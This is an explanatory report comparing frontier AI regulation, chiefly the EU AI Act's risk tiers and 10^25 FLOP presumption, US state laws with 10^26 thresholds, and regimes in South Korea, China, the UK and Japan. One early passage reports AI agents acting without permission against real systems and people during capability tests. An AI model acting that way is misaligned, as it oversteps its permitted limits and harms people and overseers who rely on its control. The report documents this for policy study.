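# The EU AI Act and other frontier AI laws compared: risk tiers, incident reporting and the EU AI Office

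## What are the frontier AI regimes, and which of them bind developers?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for example, can write software, answer medical or legal questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Few companies can build one, and most of them are in the United States or China. Governments began writing rules for such models in 2023. The European Union now has a binding law and a central office to enforce it. California has a narrower law, and New York and Illinois have passed similar ones that take effect on 1 January 2027. South Korea's general AI statute includes a duty covering very large systems. Elsewhere, including at the US federal level, developers mostly work under voluntary arrangements.

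Terms differ between jurisdictions. EU lawmakers use "general-purpose AI model", or GPAI model, a term that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces to the EU AI Act of 2024. The Act defines it as a model that learns from a large amount of data by predicting pieces of that data, performs many distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many products by other companies. The Act also defines a narrower class, GPAI models with systemic risk, which is the nearest EU equivalent of a frontier model. EU law calls the company behind the model a "provider", while the American state laws call it a "developer".

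### Why regulate the model as well as the product

Most technology law regulates particular uses. A hiring filter, a bank's chatbot and a hospital's note-taker raise different problems, and employment, finance and health already have regulators. But all three products may run on the same model. Schwab and colleagues give the usual argument for a separate layer of law covering models: training fixes a model's dangerous capabilities, every product built on the model inherits them, and nobody can see them by examining one product. For example, a model that can help someone make a pathogen has that ability whether it is used in a tutoring app or a search engine.

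Some harm also occurs before there is a product, and a law that applies only once an application is sold does little to address it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents acting without permission against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

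California's legislators gave a reason for aiming narrowly in the findings that open the state's law, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They wanted to follow the frontier of research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also conceded that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks later, and that the state might then need another law.

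The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that much of this will work, and Schwab and colleagues summarize his case in order to test it. He argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed its Act, that enforcement against American developers is politically fragile, and that countries without a frontier developer would do better to govern how people deploy models. This objection about leverage does not refute the point that capabilities originate in the model, and it has much less force in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters.

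The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so governments risk entrenching useless rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. The American state laws seem to respond to this dilemma. They mostly require developers to document and publish what they are doing about severe risks, and let them choose their own safety measures.

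### What training compute measures

Legislators need a way to identify frontier models, preferably before release, and several use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Chip makers quote a similar-looking figure in operations per second, which measures a chip's speed.

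Engineers estimate the total with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments of its training text. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold in the three state laws. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and doing useful work 40 percent of the time, would finish the training in about five weeks.

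The state laws count the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material modifications, as well as for the initial training run. This is sensible, since Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. But compute measures what went into a model, so it is only a proxy for what the model can do.

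### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the broadest of the regimes. It bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for high-risk AI systems (those used in sensitive areas such as hiring), and puts separate duties on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Its purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while keeping a single set of rules across the EU market. It applies to providers that offer a model in the EU, even if they have no office there.

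All GPAI providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers in the top tier must also deal with risks of large-scale harm. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists cyber offence, loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among these risks.

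The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025. For the following year, the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising model providers, had no power to enforce them. According to an August 2026 alert from the law firm WSGR, the Office spent that year supporting companies, receiving information and holding technical dialogues. Its powers to investigate and fine took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the Office may currently be able to act on a company's newer model but not its older one.

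The delays Leicht has in mind mostly concern parts of the Act other than its rules for AI models. The Omnibus, a 2026 regulation amending the Act, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU legislation already covers. It did not change when enforcement of the model rules begins.

### The American states and Washington

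California came first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, and the law firm DWT (2025) describes it as a set of disclosure, reporting and transparency duties. The law targets "catastrophic risk", which it ties to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

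New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a different bill but ended up close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The scope clause of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state.

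Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It too takes effect on 1 January 2027, but two of its main duties don't apply until 1 January 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Developers must then publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and handle severe risks, and undergo a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires. The three laws otherwise share most of their definitions nearly word for word, and DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a de facto national standard. That is a fair forecast for 2027, but as of December 2026 only California's law is in force.

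The federal government has no comparable statute and opposes the state ones. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Government lawyers can challenge the law, but only the courts or Congress can override it.

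The US federal approach relies on voluntary cooperation. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials finalized the framework in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders could not check what developers had agreed to.

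A second arrangement is the accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that Trump and six AI companies signed at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), company leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force agreed on 3 December to deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month. The accord is still nonbinding, even with these deadlines.

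### China, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Japan and the international schemes

China has binding rules but no single AI act. The main text for this comparison is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. The measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Services able to sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The measures are meant largely to control content and public-facing services, and they do not cover a laboratory that develops a model without offering it to the public.

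South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the domestic industry, imposes duties on "high-impact" applications, and requires risk management for systems above a compute threshold. The Act is binding, though the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

The United Kingdom relies on an institute rather than a statute. It founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests advanced models by agreement with their developers and has no power to compel access or impose penalties. Japan has a statute, the AI Promotion Act, which has been fully in force since 1 September 2025. Its main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. Companies must cooperate with government policy, and the state may investigate harmful cases and give guidance, but the act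 contains no fines.

The G7 countries issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 through the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, added a reporting scheme in which companies publish answers to a common questionnaire. Both are voluntary, and no authority can penalize a company for a poor answer.

Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as a single jurisdiction, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Apart from the EU, none of the twenty legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

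| Regime | Binding or voluntary | In force since | Addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | 1 August 2024; model duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Both |
| California SB 53 | Binding | 1 January 2026 | Models |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | From 1 January 2027 | Models |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | From 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Models |
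| US federal practice | Voluntary for developers | Order of 2 June 2026; accord of September 2026 | Models |
| China's generative AI measures | Binding | 15 August 2023 | Mainly applications |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Binding, with a grace period on fines | 22 January 2026 | Both |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | November 2023 | Mainly models |
| Japan AI Promotion Act | Statute without fines | 1 September 2025 | Both, in general terms |
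| G7 code and OECD reporting | Voluntary | October 2023; February 2025 | Both |

### Laws, codes and guidelines

The table's labels "binding" and "voluntary" are approximate. The EU, for example, uses several kinds of document at once. The AI Act is a regulation, the strongest form of EU legislation. It applies directly in every member state without a national law to implement it, and a provider that breaks it can be fined.

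Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), which is voluntary. Providers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act. A company that refuses, as Meta did in July 2025, has the same duties and must show compliance another way. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for formal European technical standards. But the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. More than 180 organizations have signed a separate code on labeling AI-generated content, which does not concern frontier safety.

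Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act. In July 2025 it published guidelines on GPAI models, which cover, among other things, when a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a provider. They create no new duties, and the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act differently. In practice companies follow them closely, because the Commission also decides whom to investigate.

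In the United States, a statute binds companies, whereas an executive order instructs federal agencies and the next president can revoke it. The state laws also give legal force to documents that began as voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count, mostly without any law requiring it. California now requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. From January, New York's attorney general will be able to seek penalties from large developers that violate their own frameworks, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Federal guidance can also become binding through state law. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document as an adequate substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules, and a developer that opts to follow the document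 but fails to do so violates California law.

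## How does the EU sort AI into risk tiers?

The EU AI Act has one set of tiers for AI systems and another for AI models. An AI system is a working application, such as a chatbot or a CV screener, and a model is the trained component inside it. The Act sorts systems by what people use them for, and models mainly by how capable they are. A system's tier does not determine its model's tier.

### Four tiers for applications

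The Act bans the most harmful uses outright. The European Commission's examples are systems that manipulate people, exploit their vulnerabilities or unfairly score them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Omnibus, added two more bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI that generates realistic nude or sexual images of an identifiable person without consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. A provider is in breach if its system is meant for such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, so misuse alone does not put the provider of an ordinary image generator in breach.

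High-risk systems are legal but must meet conditions. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that other EU legislation already regulates and that an outside body has to check. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A provider can still conclude that its listed system poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment before selling the system and must register the system in an EU database. The European Commission has to review the list every year and can amend it without new legislation, according to its FAQ (2025).

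The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) summarizes the four kinds of AI that carry transparency duties: AI that interacts with people, AI that generates synthetic content, AI that recognizes emotions or sorts people by biometric data, and AI that creates deepfakes or text published on matters of public interest. These duties come on top of the high-risk rules, so one application can be in both tiers. All other AI, such as a spam filter, has no special rules. Its maker only has to support AI literacy among its staff, as every company that provides or deploys AI must.

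| Application tier | Example | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025; the two newest bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk, listed use | Screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, regulated product | Safety component of a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | Spam filter | No special rules |

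The Omnibus postponed the two high-risk dates. The rules for listed uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. In the recitals, the EU attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, so sixteen extra months of sales mean more systems that may never have to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

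The Omnibus left the model rules almost untouched. In the chapter on GPAI models, legislators rewrote only one paragraph, on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The model tiers, the compute threshold and the providers' duties are all as they were. (The Omnibus did widen the AI Office's remit over applications.)

Suppose a software company sells an applicant ranker built on a small language model trained with 10^24 FLOP and a recipe assistant built on a leading frontier model. The applicant ranker is high-risk because hiring is on the list of high-risk uses, even though its model is far below the systemic-risk tier. The recipe assistant's model is in that tier, but the product itself falls only in the transparency tier, so the company must tell users that they are dealing with an AI and add machine-readable marks to the generated text. Swapping the two models would not change either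 product's tier.

The duties also fall on different companies. The software company is responsible for its two products, and the model developers are responsible for their models. In December 2026 the frontier developer already has duties that the AI Office can enforce, while the software company has another year before the high-risk rules apply to its applicant ranker.

### Where general-purpose models begin

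The Act's definition of a GPAI model refers to "significant generality" and a wide range of tasks but sets no compute threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. Language counts because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other type of output brings such a range of abilities.

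The figure comes from the Act's recitals, which say that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a lot of data, should count as general. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of about that size and got results between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It had proposed a different value in a public consultation, but then dropped several smaller models from the comparison because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

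The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can competently perform many different tasks. This part of the Act places no duties on developers of models that are not general-purpose, though a product built on such a model can still be high-risk.

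### High-impact capabilities and the 10^25 presumption

A GPAI model enters the top tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". It also enters if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The tier is named for systemic risk, which means a risk specific to such capabilities. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that depend on the model.

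Nobody can fully measure a model's capabilities before people start using it, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still lists this threshold.

To estimate the total, the European Commission suggests the engineers' rule from the previous section, 6 × parameters × training tokens. Take a hypothetical Model A with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

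training compute ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Model A's training compute is well above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only about a third of the threshold in the American state laws. It would cross the EU threshold after roughly 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through its training.

The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. A provider can instead estimate compute from the number of chips it used, how long they ran and their actual speed. The Commission accepts any method as long as the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. An error of that size would make no difference to Model A, but it could matter a great deal for a model whose provider estimates 9 × 10^24, since the true figure might be almost 1.2 × 10^25.

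Providers must count the compute used for the main training run, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, including data they discard. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total. Safety testing and failed experiments do not count. When a company uses distillation to teach a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model, the compute used to train the parent does not count either. This last exclusion leaves a gap, because a distilled model can inherit much of its parent's ability and stay below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would have to bring such a model into the top tier by a separate decision.

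### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers reserve their chips long before a training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute in advance. Model A's developer would know at the planning stage that training would use 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so its two weeks would start then. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it.

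A provider whose estimate falls below the 10^25 FLOP threshold must keep counting the compute it uses on the model, because the European Commission treats everything the same company later does to a model as part of that model's life. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold if its developer used another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning after release.

A provider may argue, along with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. Benchmark results are the obvious evidence, or forecast results if training is not finished. The Commission also wants to know about the model's architecture, data and expected use of tools.

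A provider cannot escape the top tier by pointing to safety measures, such as filters that stop a capable model from doing harm, because the Commission considers that the underlying risk still exists and somebody has to keep managing it. Filing an argument does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the Commission informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is treated as having been in the top tier since it met the condition.

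The rebuttal procedure probably matters more now than when legislators wrote it. The Commission expects the standard for high-impact capabilities to rise as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 until someone changes it. A model just above the threshold may therefore be far behind the most capable models by late 2026. The Commission will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold, which should help providers of mid-sized models. They must still argue the case for each model separately and meet the full obligations while they wait for a decision.

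### Designation below the line

The Commission can also place a model in the top tier when its compute is below 10^25 FLOP. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the seven criteria in Annex XIII that it must consider:

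- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins such as cost, time and energy
- the types of input and output, including specialized ones such as biological sequences
- benchmark results, autonomy, scalability and access to tools
- reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

Of the seven considerations for placing a model in the top tier, only market reach has a numerical threshold. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Passing that threshold does not automatically put a model in the top tier, since the other six considerations count too.

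It is less clear whether the Commission could designate a model without high capabilities just because it is widely used. Recital 111, which explains the classification rules, treats market impact due to reach as an alternative to high capabilities. But the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider whose model was designated only for its user numbers would have a serious argument for challenging the decision at the Court of Justice.

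A designated provider's duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and objective reasons, and again six months after a refusal. If a provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, the Commission can designate its model and fine it, and the provider's duties date back to when the model met the condition. The Commission must also keep a public list of the models in the top tier, while protecting trade secrets.

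### Moving the threshold

The Act requires the European Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without the full legislative process. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The Commission has noted that it could adjust the figure or add further thresholds. It may also add benchmarks, which would partly address the criticism that compute is a poor measure.

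So far it has done neither. In April 2026 the journalist Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold was a product of 2023 technology and that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer developers. Keeping the old one gives companies a stable rule, but it is less and less suitable for identifying "the most advanced models", and it leaves the rebuttal procedure to correct misclassifications.

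### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider itself, so the European Commission addressed this in its 2025 guidelines. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the modification meets this standard if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

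For Model A, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for the top tier. Very few companies would use that much compute to modify a model. The Commission concedes that few currently meet the test, but calls the rule forward-looking. The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed amount because processing the same additional data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would have treated large and small models differently.

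If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's compute because the developer keeps it secret, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is in the systemic-risk tier and 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise. For a model like A, this fallback is less than a third of the normal threshold, so a customer who modifies the model can become a regulated provider just because the original developer kept its compute secret.

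Someone who modifies an ordinary GPAI model has to document only the changes and the new training data. Someone who becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the full duties of the top tier. The one-third test is weak because some dangerous changes, such as fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests, take only a tiny fraction of the model's original compute. The test is indicative, so the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly alters the model's systemic risk, but a small company reading the guidelines would not expect to be covered.

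### The open-source exemption

Providers that release a GPAI model as open source do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All open-source providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, because publishing a model does not reveal what its developer trained it on.

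To qualify, a provider must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. A licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or requires large companies to buy a separate licence, but it may include proportionate safety restrictions. The provider also can't charge for the model or make money from it through compulsory support contracts or advertising on the only site that hosts it, though it can sell optional services.

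The exemption for open-source models does not apply in the top tier, which covers models with systemic risk. Legislators justified the exemption partly by the value of open models for research and growth, and partly because a published model is already transparent, which makes some paperwork redundant. The transparency argument does not apply to the top tier because providers there must also assess and reduce severe risks, and publishing a model's parameters does neither. Publication also makes a model hard to withdraw if a danger emerges later. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers of open-source models in the top tier must notify the Commission and ensure the model's safety and security, as other providers in that tier must.

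## Where do other regimes draw the line, and is compute a good measure?

California, New York and Illinois set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. South Korea uses the same number but adds two conditions. China has no compute threshold, and the main duties under its rules depend on whether a service offered to the public can sway opinion. The United Kingdom and Japan have no statutory tier for advanced models.

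### The American state laws

California's law, in the text that AGORA reproduces, applies only to foundation models, which learn from a broad data set, produce general output and can adapt to many distinctive tasks. A foundation model becomes a frontier model if its training takes more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A specialized weather model would therefore stay outside the law even if its training took 10^27 operations. Counting integer operations closes a small loophole, since developers can do some training arithmetic in whole numbers.

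The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's bill text have the same definition. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the signed Illinois act, gives the same figures.

All three laws count the compute used for fine-tuning, but a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model does not necessarily become a frontier developer. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. If a company uses 10^23 FLOP to adapt a model that took 2 × 10^26, the resulting model is above the threshold, but the company is not a frontier developer because it did only a two-thousandth of the computation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency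 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) likewise concludes that companies that only host, license or build on other developers' models fall outside New York's definition. The Illinois definition is shorter and less explicit about whose compute counts, though a court would probably read it the same way.

The EU's test for modifiers is easier to meet. A company that used 7 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the same model would pass the one-third test and become a provider in the EU, but would stay below the threshold in all three states.

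The EU and the states may also calculate different compute totals for the same model. The European Commission's guidelines count the compute a provider uses to generate private synthetic data, but the state laws do not mention this compute. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^25 for synthetic data would report 1.1 × 10^26 to the Commission, but could still argue in California that it had no frontier model.

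The heavier duties in each state apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Revenue from any source counts, so a carmaker with that much revenue would qualify if it trained a single frontier model. A start-up controlled by a technology giant would also qualify, but not one in which the giant held a minority stake without control.

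The revenue test also works with a delay. A firm that earns $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 counts as large only from 1 January 2028. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product has no revenue, so it faces only the lighter duties, however capable its model is.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have covered such a laboratory. It applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The final law uses revenue instead of compute spending.

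### South Korea's three conditions

South Korea's decree applies its safety duty to what it calls large-scale AI. According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, a system qualifies only if it used at least 10^26 FLOP in training, applies cutting-edge technology, and is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. A system above the compute threshold is therefore exempt if it fails either of the other two conditions, but the government cannot use those conditions to regulate a system below the threshold as large-scale AI.

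The science ministry was still working on the details in August 2026, when it consulted on a draft notice about how to comply. BSA, a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, responded with *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). The draft notice counts all computation related to training, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but lets companies leave out computation that did not substantially contribute to better performance. BSA complains that the draft does not define a substantial contribution. The definition matters because a developer at 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could bring its system below the threshold by excluding 6 percent of the total.

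Under South Korea's draft, a company that substantially modifies a system so that it meets the conditions takes on the entire safety duty. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a customer adds another 1.5 × 10^25. The first company has no safety duty, while the customer must assess risks from the earlier training. BSA has an interest in narrow duties, but it is right to object here, because the customer may know nothing about the original data or test results. Under California's definition, neither company would be a frontier developer, because neither used 10^26 FLOP itself, so nobody would have duties for a model that is above the threshold.

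South Korea may change its compute test. The ministry set up a working group on the act in March 2026, and BSA, which takes part, expects the group to review whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion.

### China's test of public influence

Under China's Interim Measures, a provider can pass the security assessment only if it shows that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A recommended technical standard of April 2025 turns these aims into 31 risk categories. The duty to undergo an assessment depends on public influence, so a small model behind a popular chatbot can need one even when a much larger model in a closed laboratory does not.

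Chinese authorities have considered a more graduated system. Their nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework grades risk by where and at what scale people use a system, and by how intelligent the system is. The framework mentions weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to test for such catastrophic risks.

### Three developers compared

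The table applies these tests to three invented models. Model A is the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model from the previous section. Models B and C each took 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but B's developer has $300 million in annual revenue and C's has $5 billion. Each developer trained its own general-purpose model and offers it to the public in every jurisdiction.

| Regime | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
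| EU AI Act | Presumed to be in the top tier | Presumed to be in the top tier | Presumed to be in the top tier |
| California SB 53 | Not covered | Lighter duties | Lighter and heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Not covered | Lighter duties | Lighter and heavier duties |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Not covered | Lighter duties | Lighter and heavier duties, some from 2028 |
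| South Korea AI Basic Act | No large-scale AI duty | Covered if it meets the other two conditions | Covered if it meets the other two conditions |
| China's generative AI measures | Assessment if the service can sway opinion | Assessment if the service can sway opinion | Assessment if the service can sway opinion |
| US federal framework | Voluntary; depends on hacking ability | Voluntary; depends on hacking ability | Voluntary; depends on hacking ability |
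| United Kingdom and Japan | No statutory tier | No statutory tier | No statutory tier |

The EU's tier is much wider than the states'. Model A's developer, for example, has the full top-tier duties in the EU unless it can rebut the presumption, but has no frontier duties in the three states. Models B and C could be equally dangerous, since they took the same amount of compute, yet the states put heavier duties on C's developer because it has more revenue. In the EU, lower revenue does not keep a developer's model out of the top tier.

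### Why legislators chose compute

California's law lists useful criteria for judging a threshold. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It must consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Compute has two advantages as a measure. Months before anybody can test a model, its developer can estimate how much compute the training will use. A regulator can then check the figure from chip records, without running the model or agreeing on what counts as dangerous.

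Training costs rise with compute, so a compute threshold also leaves out most small companies. At the speeds in the first section's example, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. Assuming, for illustration, that a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. Few universities or start-ups can pay that, so a developer above the threshold can usually afford some compliance work.

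Outside verification is harder, because developers often keep their training compute secret. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that the South Korean government believed no model, domestic or foreign, had yet reached 10^26 FLOP. That same month, California's governor signed a law with the same threshold. By July 2026, Schwab and colleagues were using California's threshold as the cutoff for frontier models and treating the United States and China as the two places where companies develop them. They relied on third-party estimates of compute, which put the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere below the threshold.

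Counts of models above the EU's lower threshold are just as rough. If Bertuzzi's forecast of tens of models is right, the EU's tier will include many that the American definitions leave out.

### What training compute misses

The best evidence against the measure comes from experts whom California's own governor commissioned. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, listed eight examples of frontier models as of March 2025, which they defined as the most capable foundation models. One was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, whose name refers to its 32 billion parameters. By the engineers' rule, a model of that size would need about 520 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP:

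training tokens ≈ 10^26 ÷ (6 × 3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 5.2 × 10^14

Training on 20 trillion tokens, already a large amount, would take only 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but it would have to use about 25 times as much compute as the initial training to reach the threshold. So one of the models the state's experts considered to be at the frontier was almost certainly far below the threshold the state adopted six months later. The model is no longer near the frontier in late 2026, but its age did not cause the mismatch.

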